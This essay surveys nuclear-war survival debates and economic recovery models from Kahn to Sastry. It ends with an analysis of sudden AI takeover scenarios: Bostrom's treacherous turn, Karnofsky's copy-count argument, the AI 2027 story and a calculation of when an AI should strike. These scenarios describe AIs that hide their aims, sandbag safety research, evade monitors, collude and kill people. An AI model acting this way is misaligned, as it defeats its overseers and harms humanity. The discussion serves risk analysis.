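Kahn tied all these estimates to particular dates, which made him more careful than most supporters of the idea of broken-backed war. He warned that by the early 1970s even minimum survival measures might cost tens of billions of dollars and work less reliably, because the enemy's weapons would have improved. Friends told him to stop saying that a country could survive a nuclear war, since it would no longer be true by the time people had absorbed it. He replied that the country could not reach 1975 without first getting through 1960 and 1965.

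Kahn also expected much less fighting than they did. He called a war "long" if it lasted at least a few days, and he wanted plans for wars of 2 to 30 days. The forces would fight with the weapons they already had, so civilian production would not affect the result. He thought one side would probably gain a commanding lead early and could then spare some of the enemy's cities, threatening to destroy them unless the enemy agreed to terms. Recuperation would begin after that bargain. If the enemy resumed bombing whenever the B country started to rebuild, every recovery time in the table would be meaningless.

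### Three rival views in 1960

Kahn was part of a wider argument, which Henry Rowen surveyed for the Joint Economic Committee of Congress in *National Security and the American Economy in the 1960's* (1960). Rowen was an economist at RAND, so he was not a neutral observer, but he stated his opponents' positions with some care.

Many distinguished people believed that a general nuclear war would endanger all of humanity, mainly through radiation, and so could never serve a rational purpose. Kahn brought to the hearings a statement by 52 Nobel laureates that nations must renounce force or "cease to exist". Rowen answered that radiation would shorten lives and cause cancers and genetic defects around the world, but that the worldwide dose would probably be smaller than the one people already receive from natural sources. An aggressor who made the same calculation might still start a war. Rowen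 acknowledged that scientists might discover more serious effects. In 1983 the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco and colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from the war. Neither Rowen nor Kahn had counted this kind of effect, and researchers have argued about its severity ever since.

An attack of several thousand megatons could kill more than half of all Americans, and the Soviet population was similarly exposed. If war means mutual suicide, a government should spend only on preventing it. Supporters of "minimum deterrence" wanted to cut city defences, spend nothing on civil defence and keep just enough weapons to destroy a few Soviet cities in retaliation. Rowen agreed that a country can deter an enemy without threatening total destruction. But he thought a surprise attack might leave the United States with too few weapons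 to retaliate effectively, so that the aggressor could recover quickly. He also pointed out that both sides might have good reason to avoid bombing cities.

As Rowen's answer shows, the threat of nuclear attack deters a country less if it can rebuild afterward. So the more persuasive Kahn's table was, the more reason American planners had to worry that someone in Moscow believed a similar one.

The position closest to Rowen's own was deterrence plus insurance. It was based on the difficulty of guaranteeing retaliation and the claim that wars could end in very different ways, depending on preparations and aims. On this view, the country should add shelters, air defences, forces aimed at military targets and the means to fight in a controlled way. It should defend its allies mainly with troops on the spot rather than the threat of general war.

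Kahn accepted the case for civil defence as insurance, but he also wanted it to help deter extreme provocations, such as an invasion of Western Europe. He called this Type II deterrence, to distinguish it from Type I, the deterrence of a direct attack on the United States. Type II works only if the enemy believes that the United States might start a nuclear war and accept the retaliation. In an extract from his paper that Air Force Magazine printed in 1960, Kahn wrote that a country unable to survive retaliation has in effect signed a non-aggression treaty with the Soviet Union, with almost 200 million American hostages to guarantee it. Rowen treated this wider aim as a separate view, extended deterrence, and judged it difficult, costly, uncertain and risky.

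### Could the survivors organise themselves?

Critics of the recovery estimates doubted that adding up the surviving parts of a damaged society could show how it would function. A later analysis from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that planners had greatly understated the damage nuclear war would do to society, whether the attacks were on military targets or cities.

In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, made the objection more precisely in *The Effects of Nuclear War*. It thought some people would quite probably survive even a large attack on military and economic targets, and that a few million could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances. But recovery would depend on whether the survivors could organise themselves. Country people would be more likely to survive than city people, and the survivors would lack some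 important industrial and technical skills.

Kahn's B country argument counted the people and wealth outside the big cities, but rebuilding a refinery takes engineers, managers and specialised suppliers, many of whom lived in the A country. Evacuation would save them if there was time. Kahn meant his reservists to help with repairs, housing and the continuity of government, and he estimated that at least five million Americans had suitable skills. His team could not determine from these counts whether such an organisation could hold a shattered country together.

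Kahn defended his numbers as the best available. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that calculations were more likely to understate the damage than to exaggerate it, because they left out any effect nobody had thought of. He also conceded that his team had "scarcely scratched the surface" and that the uncertainties were large enough to put even survival in question. He therefore wanted to spend up to $200 million on research before deciding on a large shelter programme. This is a strong argument for research, but it gives much less support to the book's precise-looking recovery times, since almost every omission he mentioned would make them longer.

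### Would shelters make war more likely?

Shelters can be a threat because if only one side can protect its people, that side can strike first and expect to survive the reply. Its opponent may decide to attack before the shelters are ready, or as soon as an evacuation begins. James Newman went further in his Scientific American review, calling the book "a moral tract on mass murder". *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* argues that Newman wrongly portrayed Kahn as an advocate of preventive war.

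Kahn's plans could have alarmed an opponent, even though he did not advocate preventive war. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that in a grave crisis the United States might evacuate its cities to persuade the Soviet Union to back down. If that failed, the United States might decide that war was less risky than giving way. A Soviet observer would have had trouble telling whether an evacuation was a bluff or a preparation for war. Kahn also wanted plans for a crash civil defence programme in response to lesser provocations. He said the Soviets would then have to match it, accept an inferior position, "or possibly even strike immediately". He admitted that using civil defence in this way put extra strain on the deterrence of a direct attack. Rowen also warned that a greatly expanded capability for general war might make the United States look more threatening and so invite a first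 strike.

Kahn and his allies replied that wars can start by accident or miscalculation, and that shelters save lives however a war begins. They argued that a disarmament treaty would not remove the need for shelters, since the other side might break it and then blackmail a defenceless country. In the passages that Wohlstetter collects, Kahn insisted that American forces must not look trigger-happy, because an enemy is most likely to attack when it thinks an attack is coming. A country whose weapons can survive a first strike can wait before launching them. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, which Albert Wohlstetter and Rowen wrote in 1959, accordingly recommended dispersing bombers, keeping some in the air and fitting weapons with coded locks.

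They also argued that the Soviet Union was already preparing. *The role of civil defense in Soviet strategy* (Goure, 1963) reported that Soviet planners thought a protracted war likely enough to justify considerable investment in civil defence. The planners hoped to survive the opening phase and gain nuclear superiority as the war went on. If this was right, an American programme would have been less provocative than critics feared, though each side could make the same argument about the other and keep building.

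The objection has had only a weak historical test. In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President Kennedy asked Congress for about $207 million, largely to mark and stock fallout shelters in existing buildings, much as Kahn had suggested. The Soviet Union did not attack. But the programme left most Americans poorly protected, so we can learn little from it about how Moscow would have reacted to one that gave them a good chance of survival. The objection applies most strongly to shelters combined with evacuation as a bargaining move and a large force aimed at Soviet weapons, and only weakly to stored food and radiation meters, which help survivors without making an attack much more attractive.

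### Endurance as policy in 1982

Two decades later, the ability to last through a nuclear war became an explicit aim of American policy. In May 1982 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 32 (NSDD-32), a secret national strategy that included the ability to sustain a protracted nuclear conflict. That spring the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, issued the Defense Guidance, a planning document that set out what the armed services should prepare. Richard Halloran reported its contents in The New York Times on 30 May.

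The Guidance said that if deterrence failed, American nuclear forces must "prevail" and make the Soviet Union seek an early end to the war on terms favourable to the United States. The United States would hold weapons in reserve throughout a long conflict and afterwards, so that it could always inflict very heavy damage on Soviet industry. Its communications would have to support controlled strikes throughout that time.

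Officials defended endurance as a form of deterrence. They argued that a Soviet leader might be tempted to start a war if it could disable American forces in the first hours, or if the Americans would soon run out of usable weapons. If the United States could still reply in the third week, neither plan could win. When the report caused alarm, Weinberger wrote to newspaper editors that nobody could win a nuclear war and that the ability to keep responding would help prevent one. Kahn had made a related argument in 1959, when he complained that planners thought too little about the second and third days. But he had also asked how the population would live afterwards, while the 1982 guidance dealt mainly with the endurance of weapons and their commanders.

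Those commanders were the weak point. John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, estimated in the winter of 1981–82 that about 50 nuclear weapons could probably make it impossible to direct American strategic forces to any coherent purpose. The targets included Washington, a few military headquarters and the main communications sites, all easy to find. In *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981), the Australian strategist Desmond Ball similarly concluded that control would become very hard to maintain once the two sides had used several tens of weapons. The submarines might survive for months, but their crews would not know which targets still mattered or whether the war was over.

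The administration accepted part of this criticism and gave better communications a high priority in its weapons programme. General David Jones, who retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in June 1982, doubted that money could solve the problem. He said he saw little chance of keeping a nuclear war limited or protracted, and called preparation for a long one a "bottomless pit". The Guidance also called for attacks on the Soviet political and military leadership, and it was unclear who in Moscow could agree to end the war if those attacks succeeded.

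## Economic models of recovery after nuclear attack

The planners of 1982 concentrated on how long weapons and commanders would last. Economists had been trying since the 1950s to calculate whether the people and factories left after an attack could produce enough to keep the population alive, and how long a return to normal would take. By the 1980s their answers ranged from full recovery within about fifteen years to mass starvation and decades of stagnation.

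Kahn's 1958 study contained one of the first attempts to model economic recovery from a nuclear attack. Hill (1987), in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, a review for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes how Paul Clark of RAND divided the economy into nine sectors and assumed that an attack had completely destroyed the 50 largest metropolitan areas. Clark estimated that output one year later would be 56% of its pre-attack level. Even in this simple model, output after ten years depended heavily on what the survivors decided to do. It would reach 89% of the pre-attack level if they used each new factory to make consumer goods straight away, or 128% if they held consumption down for the first five years and kept investing.

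Clark assumed that each sector would produce in proportion to its surviving capacity. This presumes that the surviving factories would have workers, fuel and parts.

### How much has to survive

Sidney Winter, also at RAND, asked when a damaged economy could sustain itself. *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (Winter, 1963) works out the limits of what surviving resources could produce, without predicting what would happen. Winter called an economy viable if, without outside help, it could feed its workers well enough to keep them working, meet fixed commitments such as defence and care for the disabled, and replace whatever wore out. Replacing worn-out equipment matters as much as food, and an AI that had got rid of people but still needed working industry would have to do it too.

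Hill sets out Winter's model. Suppose there are L workers and a stock K of capital, meaning factories, tools and vehicles. Output per worker, f(K/L), rises with the capital each worker has, though each extra machine adds less than the one before. Each worker consumes an amount c, a fraction d of the capital wears out in each period, and fixed commitments take R. The minimum viable capital stock, K*, is the one at which output only just covers all three:

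L × f(K/L) = cL + dK + R

If the surviving capital is below K* and there is no stored food, the economy shrinks. At exactly K* it stagnates, and above K* it can grow. Stored food can save an economy that starts below K*, because while people live on the stores, the output that would have fed them can go into rebuilding. A stock of S lasts for S/(cL) periods, and capital has to return to K* before the food runs out.

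Winter warned that applying this model directly would probably make recovery look too easy. The model treats all capital as interchangeable, so a surviving textile mill makes up for a lost oil refinery. It also assumes that workers have the right skills and live near the surviving plants.

In *Economic Recovery* (Hirshleifer, 1965), Jack Hirshleifer, another RAND economist, expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but thought the historical record did not justify pessimism about eventual recovery. Similarly, Hill reports that studies of earthquakes, floods and tornadoes generally found no lasting damage to the local economy, and that rebuilding often boosted it. After the Alaskan earthquake of 1964, outside aid kept food and housing prices from rising.

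But Alaska could get help from the undamaged rest of the country, and Americans would have no such help after a nationwide attack. Hirshleifer's larger cases, Germany and Japan after 1945, are closer comparisons. Their recoveries are good evidence that heavy destruction need not be permanent, but they provide little evidence about whether a society without outside help would survive the first year or two.

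### The race, with numbers

The Office of Technology Assessment took up Winter's idea in its 1979 report to Congress. It described the survivors as in a race to produce enough to cover what they consumed and replace what wore out before their stocks ran out. It expected few desperate shortages at first, apart from medicines, because far fewer people would be drawing on the stocks. Conditions would therefore get worse for some time after the attack ended.

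If stocks ran out first, people would have to live on what they were producing. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this would probably depress production further, which would cut consumption again. The decline would eventually stop, but perhaps only at "the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages". The Office judged that in the Soviet case, running out of stocks first could kill as many people as the attack itself.

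A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows how close such a race can be. Count a society's monthly need, including the replacement of worn-out equipment, as 1. Production starts at a fraction p of that need and rises by g every month. The monthly gap starts at 1 − p and closes after (1 − p)/g months. The total shortfall is the area of a triangle with those two sides, so the stocks must cover

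(1 − p)² / (2g) months of consumption.

The table compares three societies, each with four months of stocks and production that starts at 40% of need. The third is the same as the first, except that a month passes before production begins to rise.

| | Monthly rise in production | Months until production meets need | Stocks needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast repair | 5% of need | 12 | 3.6 months | Survives with 0.4 months of stocks left |
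| Slow repair | 3% of need | 20 | 6 months | Runs out in the ninth month, when production is at 65% of need |
| Fast repair, one month late | 5% of need | 13 | 4.2 months | Runs out in the eleventh month, when production is at 86% of need |

The first two societies lost and saved the same amounts, and differ only in how quickly they repair the damage. The third fails because of a one-month delay. Protecting factories beforehand also helps greatly, because the stocks a society needs grow with the square of its initial shortfall. A society that started out producing 70% of what it needs, instead of 40%, would have half the shortfall and require only a quarter of the stocks.

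Recovery would be harder in practice than the formula suggests. The formula lumps food, fuel and spare parts together, although stored grain can't feed a city that trains can't reach. It also keeps g constant, while the actual speed of repair would depend on fuel, steel and transport, which the attack might have destroyed. The more elaborate models tried to deal with these problems.

### Recovery in the input-output models

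Most early models used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry to make one unit of its product. Analysts reduced each industry's capacity by the estimated damage, then used a computer to find the largest output the remaining industries could produce together. The method is good at finding bottlenecks, industries whose losses hold back all the others.

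The results depend heavily on how strictly analysts assume that factories need their usual inputs. Hill describes a 1965 study by J. Wright and B. Smith, who simulated an attack of 6,920 megatons that left 82% of industrial capacity standing. They first assumed that every factory would need all its peacetime inputs in the usual proportions. Usable capacity fell to zero because something essential was missing somewhere in the supply chain. They then assumed that factories could do without some of those inputs, and 78% of the surviving capacity became usable.

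The early studies generally kept the peacetime proportions, but most judged the prospects of recovery favourable. The best known is a 1973 model by Francis Dresch and Sanford Baum of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). It covered fifteen sectors and simulated attacks of 250 to 1,250 one-megaton weapons. A computer divided investment among the sectors to maximise future gross national product (GNP), the total value of a country's output, while the modellers fixed consumption in advance. New capital took two years to build. Dresch and Baum concluded that GNP could return to its pre-attack level within about a decade of a heavy attack.

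*Nuclear Crash* (Sastry, Romm and Tsipis 1987), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized this model. According to the report, the model forecast complete recovery within 15 years, and the recovery paths looked remarkably alike whether the attack used 250 weapons or five times as many. The paths were similar because, as Dresch and Baum had explained, steady growth after the first two years was "built into the models". They thought this realistic because firm government controls would suppress the usual disturbances. Since a model of this kind assumes growth, it can show how quickly an economy might recover but not whether it would.

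The oddest result came from a simulated attack on oil refineries. GNP fell to 23.7% of normal in the first year and 21.8% in the second, then rose to 61.4% in the third and 93.7% in the fifth. It jumped in the third year because the refineries in the model came back all at once, two years after they were destroyed, despite a severe fuel shortage in the meantime.

Dresch and Baum called their figures upper limits. They said that their model could not handle transport bottlenecks and acknowledged that institutional problems might make the projected recovery impossible. Their forecast is best read as an estimate of what a competent government could achieve if everything it needed to govern had survived.

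### A model that could fail

FEMA commissioned a different kind of model from the consulting firm Pugh-Roberts Associates, which delivered it in 1980. It used system dynamics, a method for simulating how quantities that affect each other change over time. In such a model, supply can differ from demand, and the economy can fail to grow.

The model divides the economy into fourteen sectors, including the population, the government and imports. An attack removes people, buildings, equipment and inventories, and the simulation then moves forward about three weeks at a time. At each step, managers in every sector decide how much to make and whether to expand, based on their orders, stocks and supplies. A shortage in one sector cuts output in others, which leaves less to invest and reduces later capacity. The same loop can work in reverse and speed up a recovery.

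Sastry and colleagues first tested the FEMA model with an attack that killed 40% of the population and destroyed 40% of everything else, evenly across the sectors. GNP returned to its old level in about 25 years. The FEMA model therefore did not make collapse inevitable, whereas SRI's model had recovery built in. Surprisingly, if half the people killed were injured instead, GNP in the first year was about a third lower, because the injured needed food, housing and care but could not work.

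They then added a fuel shortage to the same attack. If the resulting lack of transport held the economy back for a year and a half, GNP stayed at about a quarter of its pre-attack level for the whole 25 years. If the shortage lasted three years, GNP stayed near 10%. The initial destruction was otherwise identical, so the difference came from the lack of transport in the early years.

Sastry and colleagues had to change the model to study a loss of petroleum properly. Petroleum made up about 30% of the energy sector's output, so in the original version losing all of it would have reduced everyone's energy by 30%. In reality, factories with other sources of energy might keep running while trucks, trains, ships and aircraft lost 97% of their fuel. In the revised model, most vehicles were therefore unusable until the survivors had rebuilt refineries, developed other fuels or built different vehicles.

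### One or two per cent of the arsenal

Their main scenario was an attack on liquid fuels with 239 weapons, less than 2% of the Soviet arsenal measured by blast effect and about 1% by total explosive energy. It destroyed over 95% of refining capacity, the commercial ports, the national oil reserve and the main pipeline junctions. Because many of these targets are in cities, about 20 million people died at once. Only 8% of manufacturing capacity was destroyed, but GNP fell by more than half in the first year.

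In the simulation, almost 60% of the population died within two years, mostly from hunger. The food was in the middle of the country, and there was no fuel to move it to the big cities on the coasts. In Winter's terms, millions of people in New York could have already lost the race to restore production before stocks ran out, even while the country as a whole had plenty in stock.

The outcome then depended on how fast transport came back and how the survivors reacted. The model includes "public confidence", which affects how hard people work, how much they save and whether they stay in organised jobs. Sastry and colleagues left this out of their main run because nobody knew how to measure it, then tried mild and moderate versions of the effect. If GNP was falling by 50% a year, for example, confidence dropped by 10% in the mild version and 60% in the moderate one.

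| Assumptions for the attack on liquid fuels | GNP over the next 25 years |
|---|---|
| Transport meets demand after about one year; no loss of confidence | Survives, but at less than a third of its old level |
| The same, with a mild loss of confidence | About a quarter of its old level for 20 years |
| The same, with a moderate loss of confidence | Complete collapse within three years |
| Transport meets demand after about two years; mild loss of confidence | Complete collapse in the second decade |

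Sastry and colleagues thought the last row was perhaps the most realistic. From these runs they concluded that 1 to 2% of the Soviet arsenal could collapse the American economy. By collapse they meant that the national economy would break up into regional ones, with some local production continuing.

They stressed that only the trends were reliable, and that the real outcome would probably be worse. They left out fallout and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, which can destroy electronics across a continent. They assumed that there was no second attack, that banks, records and communications kept working, and that the government knew where everything was and gave priority to fuel and transport. They also assumed that extra work on transport took nothing away from the rest of the economy.

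Some of the model's assumptions, however, made recovery harder. People in the model stay where they are and starve, but Sastry and colleagues conceded that survivors might instead move to the farming regions and grow food by hand, which would prevent mass starvation, although GNP would settle at a lower level. Collapse in their strict sense also appeared only in the runs with a loss of confidence, the part of the model with the least evidence behind it. The case for decades of stagnation after an attack on fuel is therefore much better supported than the case for total collapse.

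### Where the models part ways

The two models' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. After an attack on refineries, GNP fell to 21.8% of normal in SRI's model and settled at under a third in the FEMA model. SRI's modellers then brought the refineries back on schedule and let growth resume, but in the FEMA model the resulting shortage had already done lasting damage through starvation, exhausted stocks and investment that was never made.

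Neither model calculated how long the bottleneck would last. Dresch and Baum assumed that replacing lost capital would take two years. Sastry and colleagues criticised this, but they also had to assume how quickly vehicles would come back into use, and their results were very sensitive to that assumption. They thought even a year was optimistic. Building an energy plant typically took about ten years in peacetime, and refineries need steel, electricity and transport, which might all be missing.

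Hill cites a 1980 study of the petroleum industry that recommended an improvised unit for making diesel from crude oil, which could produce fuel much sooner than a rebuilt refinery. People willing to use dirty, inefficient fuel would have more options than a model based on normal refineries suggests. It is less clear whether they could find crude oil, pipes and people with the necessary skills.

The size of the bottleneck also matters. The Office of Technology Assessment examined a smaller attack on refineries, in which ten Soviet missiles carrying ten warheads each destroyed 64% of American refining capacity and killed about 5 million people. The damage would be immense, but the country could recover. With 36% of refining capacity left, the government could ban commuting by car and save fuel for food deliveries. The attack that Sastry and colleagues designed left less than 5% and also closed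 the ports. An attack aimed only at missile silos and other military targets might kill up to 20 million people, but it would create few bottlenecks, so the economy's viability would not be in doubt. The number of dead, on which Kahn based his table of recovery times, is therefore a poor guide to how long recovery would take.

Bottlenecks can also make preparation cheap. In a study that Hill describes, Bernard Sobin of the Research Analysis Corporation calculated that surviving industry could support 151 million people after a large attack. Four kinds of food processing, including flour milling and canning, limited that number. Investing $295 million in them would support another 49 million people, at about $6 per person. But an attacker can look for bottlenecks too. Sastry and colleagues argued that large stockpiles would become targets, and that stocks could delay a collapse but never prevent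 it. They're right if nobody can repair the bottleneck, but stocks could prevent a collapse if they delayed it long enough for people to make the repair.

### Organisation and surviving factories

By the late 1960s, most specialists thought that enough factories, farms and people would survive the attacks they had studied, but they were less sure that anyone could get them working together. The Office of Civil Defense's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Postattack Recovery from Nuclear War* (1967) summed up the economic studies by saying that recovery could be fairly rapid, "provided there were no management problems". The symposium's participants had more doubts about management, incentives and behaviour than about food, health or radiation.

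Jack Greene, who opened that symposium, reviewed the field again twelve years later in *Recovery from Nuclear Attack* (Greene, Stokley and Christian, 1979), which reported that years of research had found no single factor that would rule out recovery, but that nobody could prove recovery was possible. The main open questions were about human behaviour, political disorder and restarting the economy, but half of the 369 reports in the civil defence agency's library were about radiation and how to protect against it. *Civil Preparedness and Post-Attack U.S. Economic Recovery* (1979), a three-volume assessment, found that most questions of management, such as finance, communications and government authority, had been neither thoroughly analysed nor specifically modelled.

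Ordinary problems could slow recovery. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that people are reluctant to go to work if looters may empty their homes. They also want to be paid in something that has value. A government would need to know what had survived, but anyone who reported a hidden store of goods might lose it. Nobody will repair a factory if it is unclear who owns it. Each of these problems could delay recovery by weeks, and in the worked example above, one lost month was enough to turn survival into failure.

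Germany after 1945 shows how large the effect can be. Bombing and fighting had destroyed an estimated 20% of its industrial capacity, but in the months after the surrender, according to Sastry and colleagues, industrial production fell to as little as 5% of normal, at first largely because transport had stopped. The economy then stagnated until 1948, and Hill attributes much of this to economic policy. The occupying powers kept prices close to their 1936 levels while people held far more money than there were goods to spend it on. Firms could not cover their costs at legal prices, and workers had little reason to earn money they couldn't spend. In June 1948 a reform introduced a new currency, lifted many controls and changed taxes, and production recovered dramatically.

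Hirshleifer believed that the lack of working money did more harm in Germany after 1945 than social or political disorder. Other historians give more weight to other causes, and the currency reform alone may not explain the recovery. Still, Germany had factories that could run but did not, a possibility the input-output models left out. It also had occupying authorities who could issue a new currency. It is not obvious who would issue one after a nuclear attack on the United States, or who would accept it.

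Planners disagreed about what should replace the normal economy. Some wanted the government to take over all resources temporarily. Dresch designed a master schedule for the whole recovery, with 509 regional institutions sending in information, but by 1968 he had abandoned it as too unwieldy for the early months. Hill doubted that central control could work in the United States, because many administrators would be dead and the rest could not know what each plant could make or do without. Winter had suggested lighter methods, such as advisory prices based on damage estimates and guaranteed prices for a few essential goods, so that local managers would know what was scarce.

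The Office of Technology Assessment thought the Soviet government would probably keep control after an attack, using food rationing, internal passports and its experience of central planning. But Sastry and colleagues expected the Soviet Union to break up more easily than the United States, because Moscow held the country together by force. Neither had a model that could show which view was right.

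## The scenario of a sudden AI takeover

The economists' models of recovery all assume that some people survive, and are used to study whether those survivors could restart production before their stocks ran out. People who expect a sudden AI takeover doubt that anyone would reach that stage. They argue that an AI able to defeat humanity could also choose when to act, and would pick a moment that left no organised opponent.

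### The argument in five steps

Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and others have added to it since.

1. **An AI gains a large lead in ability.** Bostrom thought that an AI good enough at AI research would improve itself, and that each improvement would speed up the next. If it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, no rival project would be close behind. If the climb took decades, several rivals probably would be.
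2. **It hides its aims while it is weak.** Developers would retrain or shut down a weak AI that showed hostile aims. A capable one therefore has a reason to behave well in tests, whatever it wants. Bostrom called the later change in behaviour the "treacherous turn".
3. **It waits until success is likely.** A failed attempt could cost the AI everything, and waiting costs little while its power is growing.
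4. **Its copies act together at machine speed.** A human conspirator has to recruit people one by one, and any of them may talk. An AI can run thousands of copies of itself and strike in many places before people have worked out what is happening.
5. **Humans get no second attempt.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put great weight on this step in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers normally learn from their failures. Here they can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to win, and the methods then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough.

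Kahn noticed that a recovery plan fails if any one of its stages fails, and the same is true of a takeover plan. But the stages of a takeover are far from independent, because an AI with a big enough lead would find the later ones easier too. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the first stage.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. By "defeat" he meant that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumed the AI could do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and set aside the question of why it would attack.

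His starting point was that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He estimated that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each.

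The estimate relied on a forecast that judges computing needs by comparison with the human brain, so it could be far off. The best-known takeover story, described below, has 300,000 copies running at 50 times human speed, equivalent to about 15 million people. A workforce of that size would still be formidable if all of it worked on one secret project.

People could try to switch off the servers, so Karnofsky thought the AI systems would need at least one safe base. They might get people to rent property for them through payment, deception or blackmail, or they could disguise their activity on a company's servers as ordinary work. From such a base they could build weapons until governments hesitated to attack, as governments now hesitate to attack many small countries.

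By that point the preparation might no longer be secret. If armies know about a base but are reluctant to attack it, the standoff could last for years. Karnofsky's argument is therefore better evidence that AI could win than that it would win suddenly.

### Years of preparation and a final move that takes hours

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of this kind, and it has two endings. In the "race" ending, the United States keeps developing AI because it fears that China will overtake it.

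- **September 2027.** An American company has built Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 has aims of its own and quietly spoils the safety research that could expose it.
- **October 2027.** Agent-3, an older system that monitors Agent-4, has found that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 has been holding back. The company's safety researchers raise the alarm. The evidence is circumstantial, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system.
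- **November and December 2027.** Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials by giving excellent advice and lobbying skilfully. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits. This is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control.
- **2028.** Agent-5 manages new industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. China's leading AI is also misaligned, and the two systems agree to support each other against humans.
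- **2029.** The two governments replace both systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which they believe will serve everybody. It serves the two AIs.
- **Mid-2030.** Consensus-1 spreads a dozen diseases that cause no alarm, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the rest.

The killing takes hours, but by then humans have had no real power for about two and a half years, so the story is a poor example of a sudden takeover. Agent-5 gains control through months of persuasion. This resembles gradual disempowerment, except that Agent-5 acts deliberately.

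Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a slower takeover than their reputation suggests. An AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it, spreads copies of itself and acquires money and human helpers. It later releases an engineered virus that gives many people cancer. Governments and companies give AI more and more computers to search for treatments, while robots replace workers who have fallen ill or died.

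| Story | Preparation | Final move |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Secret, and lasting anything from days to years | Hidden weapons activate all over the world at once |
| Karnofsky | No fixed length, and partly visible once the AI systems have a base | AI systems around the world attack together |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A secret escape, then a pandemic whose cause people do not know | Humans die out after the AI has improved itself further |
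| *AI 2027* | Nearly three years, most of it in plain sight but misunderstood | Most people die within hours |

These stories leave more time for a response than their endings suggest, but only for people who recognise what is happening. In *AI 2027*, the safety researchers do recognise it, but they lose the vote. A rule that strong but circumstantial evidence is enough to suspend a system might have helped, though stored food and shelters would not have.

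### An AI that cannot afford to wait

Waiting has risks for an AI too. Developers often replace their systems, and the next version may have different aims. A rival may also become stronger first. An AI that expects either has a reason to strike early, even if its odds of success are poor.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose an AI would have a 1% chance of success if it struck today, and that the chance grows by a fixed percentage each month until it levels off at 90%. Suppose there is also a fixed monthly risk that its developers will replace it or a rival will overtake it, and that the AI counts either as a total loss. Until the chance levels off, it pays to wait another month only if

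(1 + growth) × (1 − risk) > 1.

| Monthly growth in the chance of success | Monthly risk of replacement or defeat | Best plan for the AI | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | Strike at once | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | Wait 47 months | 8% |
| 50% | 15% | Wait 11 months | 14% |
| 50% | 5% | Wait 11 months | 49% |

In the first row, the AI should attack immediately, even at odds of 100 to 1 against. This holds whether its starting chance of success is 1% or 0.01%, because the rule depends on how growth compares with risk, not on the starting chance. If many systems were in this position, people would see a series of failed attacks and have plenty of warning. The second row is also fairly reassuring, because about nine times in ten somebody replaces or defeats the AI before it is ready. The sudden takeover that Bostrom feared is most likely in the last row, where the AI's power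 grows quickly and its position is secure.

*AI 2027* avoids the problem by making the risk small. Agent-4 designs its own replacement, so it does not fear being replaced. It expects its copies to be shut down all the time and does not mind, as long as the collective survives. The rival AI in China is a greater danger, so the two AIs have to make a deal.

Such a deal would be hard to keep, because each side would gain by attacking first and no third party could punish the attacker. In the story, the two sides solve this by designing Consensus-1 together and letting it replace both of them step by step, while each checks on the other. To do this, they must know how to build an AI that reliably keeps a bargain. Humans in the story have failed to build one, though it's plausible that much more capable systems would succeed.

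An AI may also misjudge its chances, as governments do when they start wars they lose. Training does not guarantee good judgement about a kind of conflict that has never happened.

### Would conquest be worth the trouble?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has questioned whether a powerful AI would want to take over at all. His first objection is that no single AI would be in a position to take over. He notes that one party rarely holds more than 80% of the wealth among people, the revenue among firms or the power among nations. He expects power to be similarly spread among AI systems. They would differ in their training, and even identical copies might each care about their own interests.

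Barnett also argues that conquest would usually be a bad choice for an AI. War destroys resources and can end in defeat, while an AI that traded and obeyed the law could become very rich. If humans were weak enough for an AI to beat easily, they would pose little threat, so it would gain little by beating them. He put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

His critics pointed out that the comparison leaves out relations between species. Humans have far more than 80% of the power among animals, and they did not get it by trade. Humans would also remain a threat to a powerful AI as long as they could build another one with different aims. The losses from a war might seem tiny to an AI that expected to control the solar system's resources afterwards.

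The best reply is that a misaligned AI may have little time. If it has an advantage over humans but expects to lose it soon, because people are using other AI systems to make progress on alignment, it has to use that advantage quickly. Governments would struggle to negotiate a large transfer of power in a few months, and the AI would lose the element of surprise by negotiating. Barnett accepted that this was a real problem and thought the argument much stronger than the others for expecting a violent takeover. He proposed giving AI systems legal rights and a share in existing institutions before they had a reason to revolt.

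Barnett's argument is persuasive for a world in which many AI systems have similar abilities and change is slow enough for laws to keep up, but it is much less useful if one system becomes far more capable than the others.

### Defenders with AI of their own

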